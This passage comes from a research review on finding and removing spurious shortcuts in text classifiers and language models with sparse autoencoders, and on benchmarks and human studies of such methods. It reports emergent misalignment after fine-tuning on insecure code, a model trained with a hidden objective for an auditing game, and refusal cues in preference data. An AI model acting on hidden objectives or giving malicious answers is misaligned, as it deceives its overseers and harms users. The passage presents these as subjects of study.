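| None (original classifier) | 59.0 |
| Single words most correlated with a label | 64.8 |
| Suggestions from a language model, unfiltered | 65.1 |
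| Single words, with the statistical filter | 68.2 |
| Full procedure | 71.8 |

The full procedure did best, but the ten words in the second row still raised worst-group accuracy by almost six points on average. The result varied a lot between runs. All ten words were insults and none named an identity group, so an improvement in worst-group accuracy does not prove that a method has found the shortcut that defines the groups. With the repair that uses a second small model, however, the single words beat the full procedure, by 69.3% to 66.0%.

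One of the ten automatic rules was also about insults, such as "idiot" and "stupid". It had the largest effect of all: editing these words out lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Most people would not call an insult a spurious cue, because it is a good reason to call a comment toxic, although a classifier that misses toxic comments without such words does have a fault. Statistics and editing can show that a classifier relies on a word, but not whether it should. GPT-4o makes that judgement when it proposes the rules, and a person might well have overruled it here.

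The editing test filters out some legitimate cues. In film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" passed the statistical filter, but the researchers could test only 13 rules based on such words, and none passed the editing test. If an edit removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative, the classifier can still recognize it as negative from the other words.

### How far this answers the reply

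*UNMASK* shows that a program can find and name shortcuts in text without a sparse autoencoder and without being told what to look for. A full run on MNLI cost about $10 in language-model fees. These results weaken the claim that SHIFT has a special advantage in finding shortcuts.

The MNLI result is weaker evidence that the search can find unknown shortcuts, because researchers had been writing about negation and word overlap in such data since 2018. GPT-4o's training data probably included some of that work. Ravuru and Srivastava chose MNLI and these two classifiers because earlier studies had established which shortcuts the classifiers use. They also ran the search on examples of better and worse chatbot answers. In one part of the data, the worse answers differed mainly in length and formatting. In another, apologetic refusals were strongly linked to people's ratings. The researchers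 had no classifier for this data, so they could not check whether a model used these cues.

The rules can describe only what a short program can compute from the text, so they can't describe topic, style or meaning. An internal feature would be most valuable for shortcuts of these kinds, but nobody has yet compared the two methods on one.

*UNMASK* would also work poorly on SHIFT's biographies. Nearly every nurse's biography contains female pronouns, so the filter for rules that cover more than 90% of a class would probably discard the pronoun shortcut. The filter is optional, but the later steps need counterexamples, and the training data has no male nurses or female professors. Almost no texts would have a pronoun that suggests the wrong label, and DFR would have two empty groups. The procedure might find the shortcut through edited texts but could not repair the classifier in its usual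 way. Marks thinks interpretability is most useful in this situation, although deleting the pronouns would also work.

### Removing a shortcut without naming it

Some methods change the training so that the classifier relies less on shortcuts, without first looking for a recognisable cue. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) do this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* for linear classifiers trained on a network's activations, the same kind that SHIFT uses.

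Suppose a shortcut moves the activations to +5 or −5 along one direction, and the real cue moves them to +1 or −1 along another. To produce a score of ±1, the classifier needs a weight of 0.2 on the shortcut or 1 on the real cue. Training usually penalises the squares of the weights, which are 0.04 and 1, so it pushes the classifier towards the shortcut. Whitening removes this effect by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated.

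Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on the photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, but made no significant difference on MNLI, where negation words defined the groups. Whitening helps only if the shortcut lies along directions with a large variance, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not lie along such directions. They add that a classifier might legitimately need those words to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

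In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (May 2026) looked for the shortcut in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. They worked with models that write text, not classifiers. They started from the premise that further training on a narrow set of examples can teach a model more than the intended task. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

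In this kind of training, each of the model's weight matrices keeps its original values and receives an added adjustment ΔW. Any such matrix is a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part measures how far the incoming activations point along v_i and adds a proportional amount to the output along u_i. The number σ_i is the strength of the part, and the strongest comes first. The researchers argue that the first part represents the shortcut if three assumptions hold:

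1. The shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every training example, and only the size of the push varies.
2. The task is complex, so its pushes are spread over many directions.
3. The shortcut's average push is much larger than the task's, because the original model did not expect the shortcut and the task to go together.

They prove that, if u_S and v_S are the shortcut's true directions,

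$$|u_1^{\top}u_S|\,|v_1^{\top}v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\,\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r}} - \text{noise}$$

where ‖μ_T‖ is the size of the task's average push, ᾱ is the size of the shortcut's, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. The noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. A value of 1 on the left means a perfect match. If the task's push is a fifth of the shortcut's and spread over 25 directions, the match is at least 1 − 0.4/5 = 0.92, apart from noise. If the two pushes are equally large and the task has only four directions, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

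The method, called GRASP, trains the model once in the ordinary way and records u₁ and v₁ for each adjusted matrix. It then discards the adjustments and trains again from the original model. At every step it removes the recorded direction from the gradient g:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u_1^{\top} g\, v_1)\, u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

If u₁ and v₁ are both (1, 0), this sets the top left entry of g to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. Whatever the original model represented along that direction remains. In this respect GRASP removes less than P-ClArC or SHIFT, which delete a direction or a feature from the activations.

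| Training data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary training | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial advice from Reddit | Right-leaning answers on politics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

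The figures for misaligned answers exclude incoherent ones. Before training on the financial advice, the model's rate of right-leaning answers was 33.6%, so GRASP removed just over half of the drift.

On the first task, GRASP can be compared with an earlier method that ablated selected features of a sparse autoencoder during training on the insecure code. That method left 2.4% of answers misaligned and scored 87.3% on the task, worse than GRASP on both counts. It also needed people to identify the unwanted features, whereas GRASP needs no labels. This is direct evidence that sparse features are not always the best way to remove an unwanted effect. However, it comes from one dataset, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose their datasets because the three assumptions seemed likely to hold there.

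GRASP doesn't show what the shortcut is, because its directions are unlabelled. The strongest part of ΔW is the shortcut only if the third assumption is true. If the task dominates instead, the same procedure would remove part of what the model learned for the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the directions and using domain knowledge to judge whether they are worth removing. SHIFT also relies on a person to make this judgement.

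GRASP would be a poor fit for the linear classifier in SHIFT's experiment. That classifier chooses between two professions with a single list of weights, so its ΔW has only one direction, which mixes gender and profession. Removing that direction from the gradient would hinder learning of both cues, and the classifier could still learn gender along the remaining directions.

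## SHIFT as an automatic benchmark, and an audit of it

Researchers can't compare the many designs for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by checking their features against the concepts a language model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Instead, they usually measure how accurately an SAE rebuilds the activations and how few features it uses at a time. Neither measures whether the features are useful. Karvonen and colleagues proposed using SHIFT as a more practical test. If an SAE has separate features for gender and profession, ablating the gender features should stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. They called the score Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). To compute it for many SAEs, they had to automate the step in which a person reads the features.

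### Ranking the features and judging them

The team trained a linear classifier on a biased set, such as male professors and female nurses, and ranked the features of an SAE for the same layer. The attribution score of feature i is

$$I_i = (\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{w})\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\big)$$

Here **v**ᵢ is the feature's direction, **w** is the classifier's weight vector, and the last two terms are the feature's average activations in the two classes. The dot product is how much one unit of the feature raises the classifier's score. This is exact because the classifier is linear and is applied to the same layer as the SAE.

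Suppose a feature for female pronouns has a dot product of 0.5 and an average activation of 3.2 for nurses and 0.2 for professors. Its attribution is 0.5 × (3.2 − 0.2) = 1.5. If a feature for full stops has a larger dot product, 0.8, but an average activation of 4 in both classes, its attribution is 0 because it doesn't help tell the classes apart.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then replaced the human judge. For each of the highest-ranked features, the team gave Claude five passages where the feature was most active and the words the feature promoted. Claude rated how closely the feature was related to each concept on a list, from 0 to 4. The team ablated the features that Claude rated as unrelated to the intended task. Claude often gave a 0 to features that were related, so the team counted any rating of 1 or more as related.

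To check the judge, the researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the instructions where the ratings differed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected from chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If both the judge and the researchers had called half of the features related, chance agreement would be 50%, and these values would mean agreement on 72% and 79% of the features. The researchers considered this good enough. It may flatter the judge slightly, since they seem to have measured agreement on the same examples that they used to improve the instructions.

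The judge was not blinded to the shortcut either, since its list of concepts included "gender" alongside the professions. The decision to ablate depends only on the ratings for the intended task, so the procedure could run without naming the shortcut, but the team did not report testing this.

### Choosing features with labels instead

The team also tried a faster version without a judge. They trained a second classifier to predict gender, ranked the features by their attribution to that classifier, and ablated the top ones. Marks and colleagues had used the same idea, which they called the "feature skyline".

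Only the version with a judge resembles discovering a shortcut, because the judge needs to understand the task but not the shortcut. The faster version requires somebody to have already identified the shortcut and labelled texts for it. It also requires texts that separate the shortcut from the task, such as biographies of male nurses, and SHIFT was designed to work without such texts.

Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81 across SAEs, and the judge rated most of the label-selected features interpretable. This suggests that the fast version, without the judge, is a reasonable substitute for comparing SAEs. These results don't show that the judge would pick the same features, or that it could recognise a shortcut nobody had labelled.

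### From accuracy to a score

SCR measures how much of the possible improvement an ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on a balanced set, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. The table shows the team's best results with any SAE, in per cent.

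| Model | Professions | Profession: before | Profession: after | Gender: before | Gender: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor / nurse | 72 | 91 | 77 | 52 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect / journalist | 63 | 88 | 86 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor / nurse | 86 | 65 | 64 | 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect / journalist | 80 | 55 | 69 | 94 |

If the oracle for the first row scored 95%, the ablation would have closed 19 of the 23 points between 72% and 95%, for a score of 0.83. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the ablation made the classifier worse.

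In the Gemma rows, profession accuracy falls and gender accuracy rises because the team reversed the task. The Gemma classifiers had relied mostly on profession, which left little to repair, so the team ablated the *profession* features to make the classifier predict gender. This tests whether an SAE separates two concepts, but the "shortcut" is then whichever concept the researchers decide to remove. They also adjusted the classifier's training to get a usable mixture of the two concepts, because with large training batches the Gemma classifier hardly used gender at all.

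To rely less on one dataset, the team added Amazon reviews, where the task is to recognise the product category and the shortcut is whether the review is positive. In one pair, the classifier has to tell book reviews from CD reviews. They ran this test only on Gemma, because classifiers trained on Pythia's activations were poor at recognising the categories.

The experiments also produced a way to run SHIFT with less compute, using a single TopK SAE. This newer design keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. On Pythia, one TopK SAE raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, while older SAEs placed throughout the model reached 88%.

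### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes SCR as one of eight tests, which it applies to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. It drops the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases, and instead uses labels for the shortcut to choose features. Its SCR test uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. The main results come from ablating 20 features, which is still few enough for a person to read.

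On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs generally had the highest SCR scores at the usual levels of sparsity, and the original ReLU design had the lowest. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activations several times, first from a small part of its dictionary and then from larger parts. This favors storing general concepts in the small part and details in the rest. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at rebuilding activations, so researchers who looked only at the usual measures would have missed their advantage in SCR. That advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because this smaller model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

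For most other designs, a larger dictionary led to a *lower* SCR score. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that large dictionaries split concepts into pieces. A single feature for female pronouns might become several, such as one for "she" at the start of a sentence and another for "her" before a noun, so 20 ablations would remove less of the concept. The drop persisted when they varied the number of ablated features, which counts against the simpler explanation that 20 features are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. If concepts are split, a person using SHIFT would also have to find and reject every piece.

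### SAEs trained for one subject

SAEs trained on general text may lack features for concepts that are rare in it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to fix this by training existing SAEs further on text about one subject. For the biographies, they started from five examples and used a search program to collect eight million tokens of similar passages from The Pile. They then repeated the Pythia experiment with the specialised SAEs. All figures are percentages on the balanced set.

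| SAEs | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, one eighth of the features | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, one eighth of the features | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

The comparison behind the 12.5-point gain for the worst group may not be fair. Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels rather than human judgement to choose features, and tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them to find the number that gave the best profession accuracy. Their figures for the general SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues published for 55 features chosen by people. Some of the gain could therefore come from the labels and the tuning. The gain also nearly disappears once the classifier's final layer is retrained.

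The last two rows are better evidence for specialisation. For these, the researchers kept only 4,096 of each SAE's 32,768 features, to imitate an incomplete dictionary. With the reduced general SAEs, the classifier still followed gender in 68.2% of cases after the ablation and in 68.8% after retraining. Error terms make this failure possible. Training these SAEs further on biographies closed most of the gap. This approach still requires knowing which subject to collect text about, but not which shortcut to look for.

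### Three tests of the benchmark

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SCR and five other SAEBench measures in May 2026. The audit asks whether a score stays the same when the test is repeated, whether it improves as an SAE is trained, and whether it matches the SAE's true quality on artificial data where the right features are known. SCR's results depend heavily on how many features are ablated:

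| Features ablated | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Change per billion tokens, BatchTopK | Change per billion tokens, Matryoshka | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.65 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.063 | −0.083 | −0.046 | −0.15 |
| 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.038 | −0.066 | −0.64 |

Chanin ran SCR five times, with different random seeds, on a standard Gemma SAE with about 65,000 features. Ablating ten features gave an average score of 0.174, which means it closed about a sixth of the gap between the biased classifier and the oracle. The standard deviation was 0.008, so a difference between two SAEs tested once each is statistically reliable if it exceeds about 0.031 (3.93 standard deviations). A smaller SAE for the same layer, with about 16,000 features, scored 0.287. That difference is far too large to be noise, and it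 agrees with SAEBench's finding that larger dictionaries tend to score lower.

Noise is a greater problem when the SAEs are similar. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each. With ten features ablated, a different variant had the best SCR score for each starting point. Chanin notes that this would happen fairly often by chance, but differences between the variants also accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores.

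**Scores during training.** Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the total number of active features per batch of tokens. The table gives one of each. With ten features ablated, SCR fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs. At −0.065 per billion tokens, SCR would drop by about 0.09 over the last 1.4 billion, which is half the standard SAE's score. With 50 or more features ablated, the score fell for all four. Meanwhile, the SAEs got steadily better at reconstructing the activations.

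Karvonen and colleagues had found the opposite, that scores rose during training on average, and offered this as a sign that SCR works. The two findings are compatible because the original SAEs gained 85% of their score in the first 20 million tokens, and Chanin measured the trend only after the first 100 million.

**Comparing with known features.** The artificial data come from a generator designed for this purpose in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions, so the directions must overlap, as superposition predicts for real models. For each sample, the generator switches on a few features, multiplies each one's direction by a strength and adds the results to a constant. This gives the kind of sum that an SAE tries to recover. Some features can be active only if a more general one is, just as every golden retriever is a dog.

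The main measure of true quality pairs each SAE feature with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. For the SCR test, Chanin chose one true feature as the task and another as the shortcut, or sometimes a combination of two, and trained a classifier on samples where the task and shortcut were either both present or both absent.

Chanin measured the rank correlation between the SCR scores of 35 SAEs and their true quality. A rank correlation is +1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was a respectable +0.65 with ten features ablated, but −0.64 with 500, where the better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions and their exact strengths. Even with ten features ablated, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

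Ablating a fixed number of features may be part of the reason. A perfect SAE represents the shortcut with one or two features, so ablating ten also removes at least eight others, some of which the classifier may need. If an SAE splits the shortcut across ten features, the same ablation removes fewer unrelated ones.

The correlation also varied with the artificial data, from +0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the generator with ten features ablated. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these figures are rough. Even the +0.65 may therefore not carry over to real language models, where nobody can measure true quality directly.

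### Ranking SAEs and repairing a classifier

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR to evaluate SAEs. The audit undermines any claim that one SAE is better than another because it has a higher SCR score, especially when the difference is small or many features are ablated. Researchers have continued to make such comparisons. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), published in the same month as the audit, uses SCR as evidence that its training method produces more useful features. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026) still describes SCR as a measure of how well an SAE can "find and remove" spurious correlations, although SAEBench's version measures only removal because researchers supply the labels for the shortcut.

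Other results also favor Matryoshka SAEs. They did best on several of SAEBench's other tests, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that they matched the true features best on the artificial data.

The audit leaves open whether ablation can repair a given classifier. Marks and colleagues answered this for one task by measuring the same classifier before and after the repair, a comparison that doesn't depend on ranking SAEs. SCR also omits SHIFT's optional last step, retraining the classifier. By the SCR formula, their ablation on Gemma would score only (76.0 − 67.7)/(95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30. After retraining, the classifier matched the oracle, for a score of 1. A low SCR score is therefore weak evidence that a repair will fail.

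The audit does contain some evidence that ablation works for the right reason. In a smaller version of the test, the Gemma SAE with about 16,000 features scored 0.208. When Chanin shuffled its feature directions, so that each feature removed the wrong thing, the score fell to about zero. An SAE with random weights also scored about zero. Some measures that did better in the rest of the audit gave the shuffled and intact SAEs the same score.

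Chanin treats a fall in SCR scores during training as a fault in the benchmark, assuming that more training makes an SAE better. But SCR measures success at a real task, so a fall also means that ablating ten features of the more fully trained SAE repaired these classifiers less well. Features can come closer to the model's own concepts and still be less useful for removing gender when only ten are ablated.

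This matters most to someone who has no balanced set to test a repair on and so must choose an SAE by its results on other tasks. The audit suggests that an SCR score is a poor guide for that choice.

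## People inspecting the features of text models

SHIFT's developers judged the features themselves. In a few other studies, people outside the development team inspected the internal features of text models. None of these studies repeated the blinded test of saliency maps using features instead of maps, so they offer only indirect evidence of how such a test would turn out.

### Word clouds for hidden features

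Four years before SHIFT, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, described a similar way for people to repair a text classifier. Their main classifiers were small convolutional networks, which scan a text for phrases of two to four words. Each network had 30 hidden features just before its last layer. People could look at all of them, so the method needed neither a sparse autoencoder nor a ranking. It has four steps:

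1. For each feature, collect the phrases in the training texts that activated it, and draw them as a word cloud, with larger type for phrases that activated it more.
2. Ask ten workers on Mechanical Turk which class the word cloud fits.
3. Compare the majority's answer with the class that the feature supports in the network, and disable the feature if they differ.
4. Retrain the last layer on the original data, with the earlier layers frozen.

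With some features disabled, the class probabilities are

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W}\odot\mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Here **f** contains the feature values, **W** contains the weight from each feature to each class, and **b** contains a constant for each class. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The mask **Q** starts as all ones, and disabling a feature sets its column to zero.

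Suppose that in a woman's biography, the feature for surgical phrases has a value of 1 and the feature for female pronouns has a value of 2. Each unit of the first adds 2 to the classifier's score for "surgeon", and each unit of the second adds 1.5 to its score for "nurse". The scores are 2 and 3, so the classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 73%. Disabling the pronoun feature lowers the "nurse" score to 0 and raises the probability of "surgeon" to 88%.

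The workers have an easier task than SHIFT's judges because they only have to say which class a word cloud fits. The third step then uses any mismatch to repair the model. If a worker sees a cloud of pronouns and answers "it could be either", that answer counts as a vote to disable the feature, even if the worker doesn't suspect a shortcut.

To check that such answers are informative, the team trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so that some features would be poor. They ranked each network's features by how well the workers' answers matched the weights, then disabled ten at a time. The table gives macro F1, a score that combines precision and recall, averaged across classes, with a maximum of 1.

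| Features disabled | Restaurants, convolutional | Products, convolutional | Restaurants, LSTM | Products, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Ten rated best | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Ten rated worst | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |

Every row after the first disables the same number of features, so the differences between those rows reflect the workers' judgement. SHIFT's experiments had no such check. In the convolutional networks, disabling the features that workers rated best hurt the classifier most. In the LSTM for restaurant reviews, disabling the ten best-rated features made almost no difference. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds described the LSTM's features inaccurately and so misled the workers.

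### Surgeons, nurses and abusive posts

The team then tested FIND on gender bias. The biographies came from Bias in Bios, the collection that SHIFT later used, but the task was to tell surgeons from nurses. The data already had a gender imbalance, so the team did not plant a shortcut. They firmly told the workers not to treat gendered terms as a sign of either class, so this was a test of removing a known shortcut.

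The team measured bias by comparing error rates. If "nurse" counts as the positive answer, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of surgeons whom the classifier calls nurses. The false positive equality difference is

$$\mathrm{FPED} = |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{male}}| + |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{female}}|$$

where the last two rates use only texts with male or female terms. If the classifier calls 5% of all surgeons nurses, but 3% of those with male terms and 17% of those with female terms, the FPED is 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14. The false negative version, FNED, does the same for nurses whom the classifier calls surgeons.

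The second dataset consisted of Twitter posts labelled as abusive or not. Classifiers trained on it tend to classify posts about women as abusive. The figures are averages over three networks for each dataset.

| Texts | Who chose the features | Disabled, of 30 | Accuracy | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Nobody (original) | 0 | 95.1% | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies | Workers | 11.3 | 93.5% | 0.163 | 0.149 |
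| Biographies | One annotator | 12 | 93.4% | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Twitter posts | Nobody (original) | 0 | 82.1% | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Twitter posts | Workers | 12 | 80.8% | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Twitter posts | One annotator | 18 | 79.1% | 0.205 | 0.184 |

On the biographies, the workers' choices more than halved the FNED and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. But the workers kept features whose phrases mixed gender with the job, such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". One annotator then reviewed all the word clouds again and disabled every feature with prominent gendered phrases. This reduced the bias further with almost no additional loss of accuracy.

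On the Twitter posts, the workers' choices made the bias worse. They had again kept features that combined gendered words with abuse, and the retrained last layer may have given them more weight. The annotator's stricter rule brought the bias slightly below its original level but disabled more than half of the features.

The team did not test networks that lost the same number of random features, so some of these changes could come from retraining with fewer features. The results still show the problem with a feature that carries both a shortcut and a legitimate cue, since keeping it preserves the shortcut and disabling it removes the cue. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues expect FIND to work better on representations that separate concepts, as sparse autoencoders try to do. They also note that larger networks, such as BERT with 768 features before its last layer, have too many features for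 this procedure.

### Names in newsgroup messages

Another of their experiments comes closer to removing a shortcut that the workers had not heard about. It used messages about Christianity and atheism from the same source as the word-deletion experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, but without the headers and footers. The networks had learned to treat people's names, such as Keith and Schneider, as signs of atheism. The researchers asked the workers only which class each word cloud fitted, without mentioning names.

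Their answers disabled 14.3 of the 30 features on average. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on messages from the same source, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues collected. This is the pattern one would expect from removing a shortcut, because the names had helped only on the messages.

The researchers knew beforehand that these messages contain many such cues, but the workers did not need to know. The study is good evidence that people can help remove an unfamiliar shortcut by describing features one at a time. It doesn't show that features are better than words for this, because no comparison group marked words instead. The workers also didn't have to decide whether the classifier was fit to use, which participants in the blinded saliency study struggled to do.

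The benefit was much smaller where the data had no obvious artefacts. In clothing reviews, the workers' answers disabled six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews. Macro F1 on music reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701.

### Half an hour with a news classifier

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, September 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that lets people explore a classifier for themselves, whereas FIND's workers saw only one word cloud at a time. The paper also reports a small trial of the tool. The classifier in the trial was a version of BERT that sorts articles from the AG News collection into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features, exactly eight of them active for each token, on the activations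 of one of the classifier's layers.

SAEfarer ranks features by the classifier's answers on the articles that activate them. To investigate why the classifier mistakes technology articles for business news, a user selects technology as the true label and business as the predicted label. If a feature is active in 200 articles and the classifier makes this mistake on 30 of them, the feature scores 15%. The user can then read example passages, see how the classifier's probabilities vary with the feature's activation, and type in new text to see whether it activates the feature.

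Five PhD students tried the tool in two-hour video calls. They all worked on interpretability or explainability and were familiar with sparse autoencoders. After a tutorial and some practice on another model, they had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier. The team suggested looking for features associated with particular labels or with mistakes, and for anything surprising. The study had no planted shortcut and no control group.

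Some students found features with high error rates whose example passages made the errors seem reasonable. One such feature was linked to technology articles that the classifier had classified as business news. But the tool showed only a few words around each activation, so the students couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article had the wrong label.

They had other difficulties too:

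- Some features had no clear meaning.
- A feature that responded to a passage in its original article could respond differently when a student copied the passage into the test box, because the rest of the article also affects the activations.
- Most of the students wanted to see all the features active in one text, but the tool displayed them one at a time.

One student said that the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

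Kerrigan and colleagues measured the students' opinions through interviews, which they analysed for themes, and a standard usability questionnaire, on which the tool averaged 79 out of 100. They do not report how many errors the students explained, which surprising features they found or whether anyone identified a shortcut. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether features reveal shortcuts, but it suggests that working with thousands of features for half an hour can frustrate even specialists.

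Unlike SHIFT's ranking, SAEfarer's ranking measures only correlation, so a feature for sports statistics will rank high for the sports label even if the classifier ignores it.

With both methods, the passages where a feature is most active can give too narrow an idea of what it responds to. One SAEfarer feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons but also, more weakly, to international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the space shuttle, and more weakly to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. SHIFT's judges also read the most active passages, so they could underestimate what ablating a feature would remove.

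### Features as hints

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026), Yan, Yu and colleagues tested whether descriptions of features help people make correct judgements. They describe this controlled experiment as the first human study, to their knowledge, of whether SAE features are useful for a practical task. The researchers wanted to know how a language model's behaviour changed as they trained it to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, so the task was not to find a shortcut.

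They ran transcripts of the games through a second language model with an SAE and looked for features that became more or less active as training went on. A language model then grouped related features and described each group. According to one description, the player increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence. For comparison, the team also had language models summarise the transcripts and suggest changes, without an SAE.

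The 32 participants each saw five pairs of short excerpts, each pair containing one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came later. They then saw the same pairs again with one of these descriptions as a hint. Without hints they were right 48% of the time, which is about chance.

| Source of the hint | Hints tested | Hints with accuracy above 48% | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
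| Groups of SAE features | 12 | 7 | 20% to 100% |
| Language-model summaries | 6 | 1 | 0% to 89% |

Every answer was right with the hint about spheres of influence, but only 20% were right with a hint about the use of foreign languages. The researchers found that several of the pairs with the foreign-language hint contained no foreign language. They conclude that features which seem interesting can be hard to use and may even harm people's understanding.

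The figures for individual hints are rough. Each person answered at most ten questions, half of them without a hint, so there were at most 160 answers with hints, or about nine for each hint. Nine random guesses would include seven or more right answers, or two or fewer, 18% of the time. Every published difference is also relative to the same 48%, although some pairs may have been much easier than others.

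Three developers of the game environment had earlier judged whether each description was worth exploring, without knowing which method had produced it. Their approval rate was 90% for the language-model summaries, 85% for groups of features and 63% for single features. Yet only one of the six summaries helped the participants. Marks and colleagues had relied on ratings when they reported that people found SHIFT's features easy to interpret, but high ratings of this kind do not guarantee that people can use the features.

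Language models made better use of the hints than people did. When the models judged similar pairs, 26 of 29 groups of features significantly improved their accuracy. If this also holds for shortcuts, a language model might judge features better than a person would, but nobody has tested that here.

Participants with a hint had been told what to look for, so they were closer to confirming a suspicion than to finding something unknown. In a blind auditing game, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams discovered the objective. But they could combine sparse autoencoders with tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data, so their success is not evidence that features alone would have been enough. A hidden objective in a chatbot also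 differs from a classifier's shortcut.

### "I hope it is correct"

In one case, sparse features led researchers to an unwanted pattern that nobody had planted and they were not looking for. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Tulu-3, a chat model that its developers made by training Llama-3.1-8B on example prompts and responses. They wanted to find any property of the prompts that went with an unexpected property of the responses.

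The features came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which served only as a reader. For each text, the researchers recorded which of about 65,000 SAE features were active anywhere in it. They then measured how often two features occurred together, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both features. The result is 0 if the features occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 10,000 texts, and 50 texts have both. Chance predicts one such text, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 50, and the NPMI is 3.91/5.30 = 0.74.

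Most strong pairs are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet", so the method discards pairs whose labels have similar meanings. A person has to inspect the rest. In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, a 2025 post about the same project, Nick and Lily put the number of possible pairs at about two billion. They warn that many of the top candidates result from poor labels or from a single token that activates both features.

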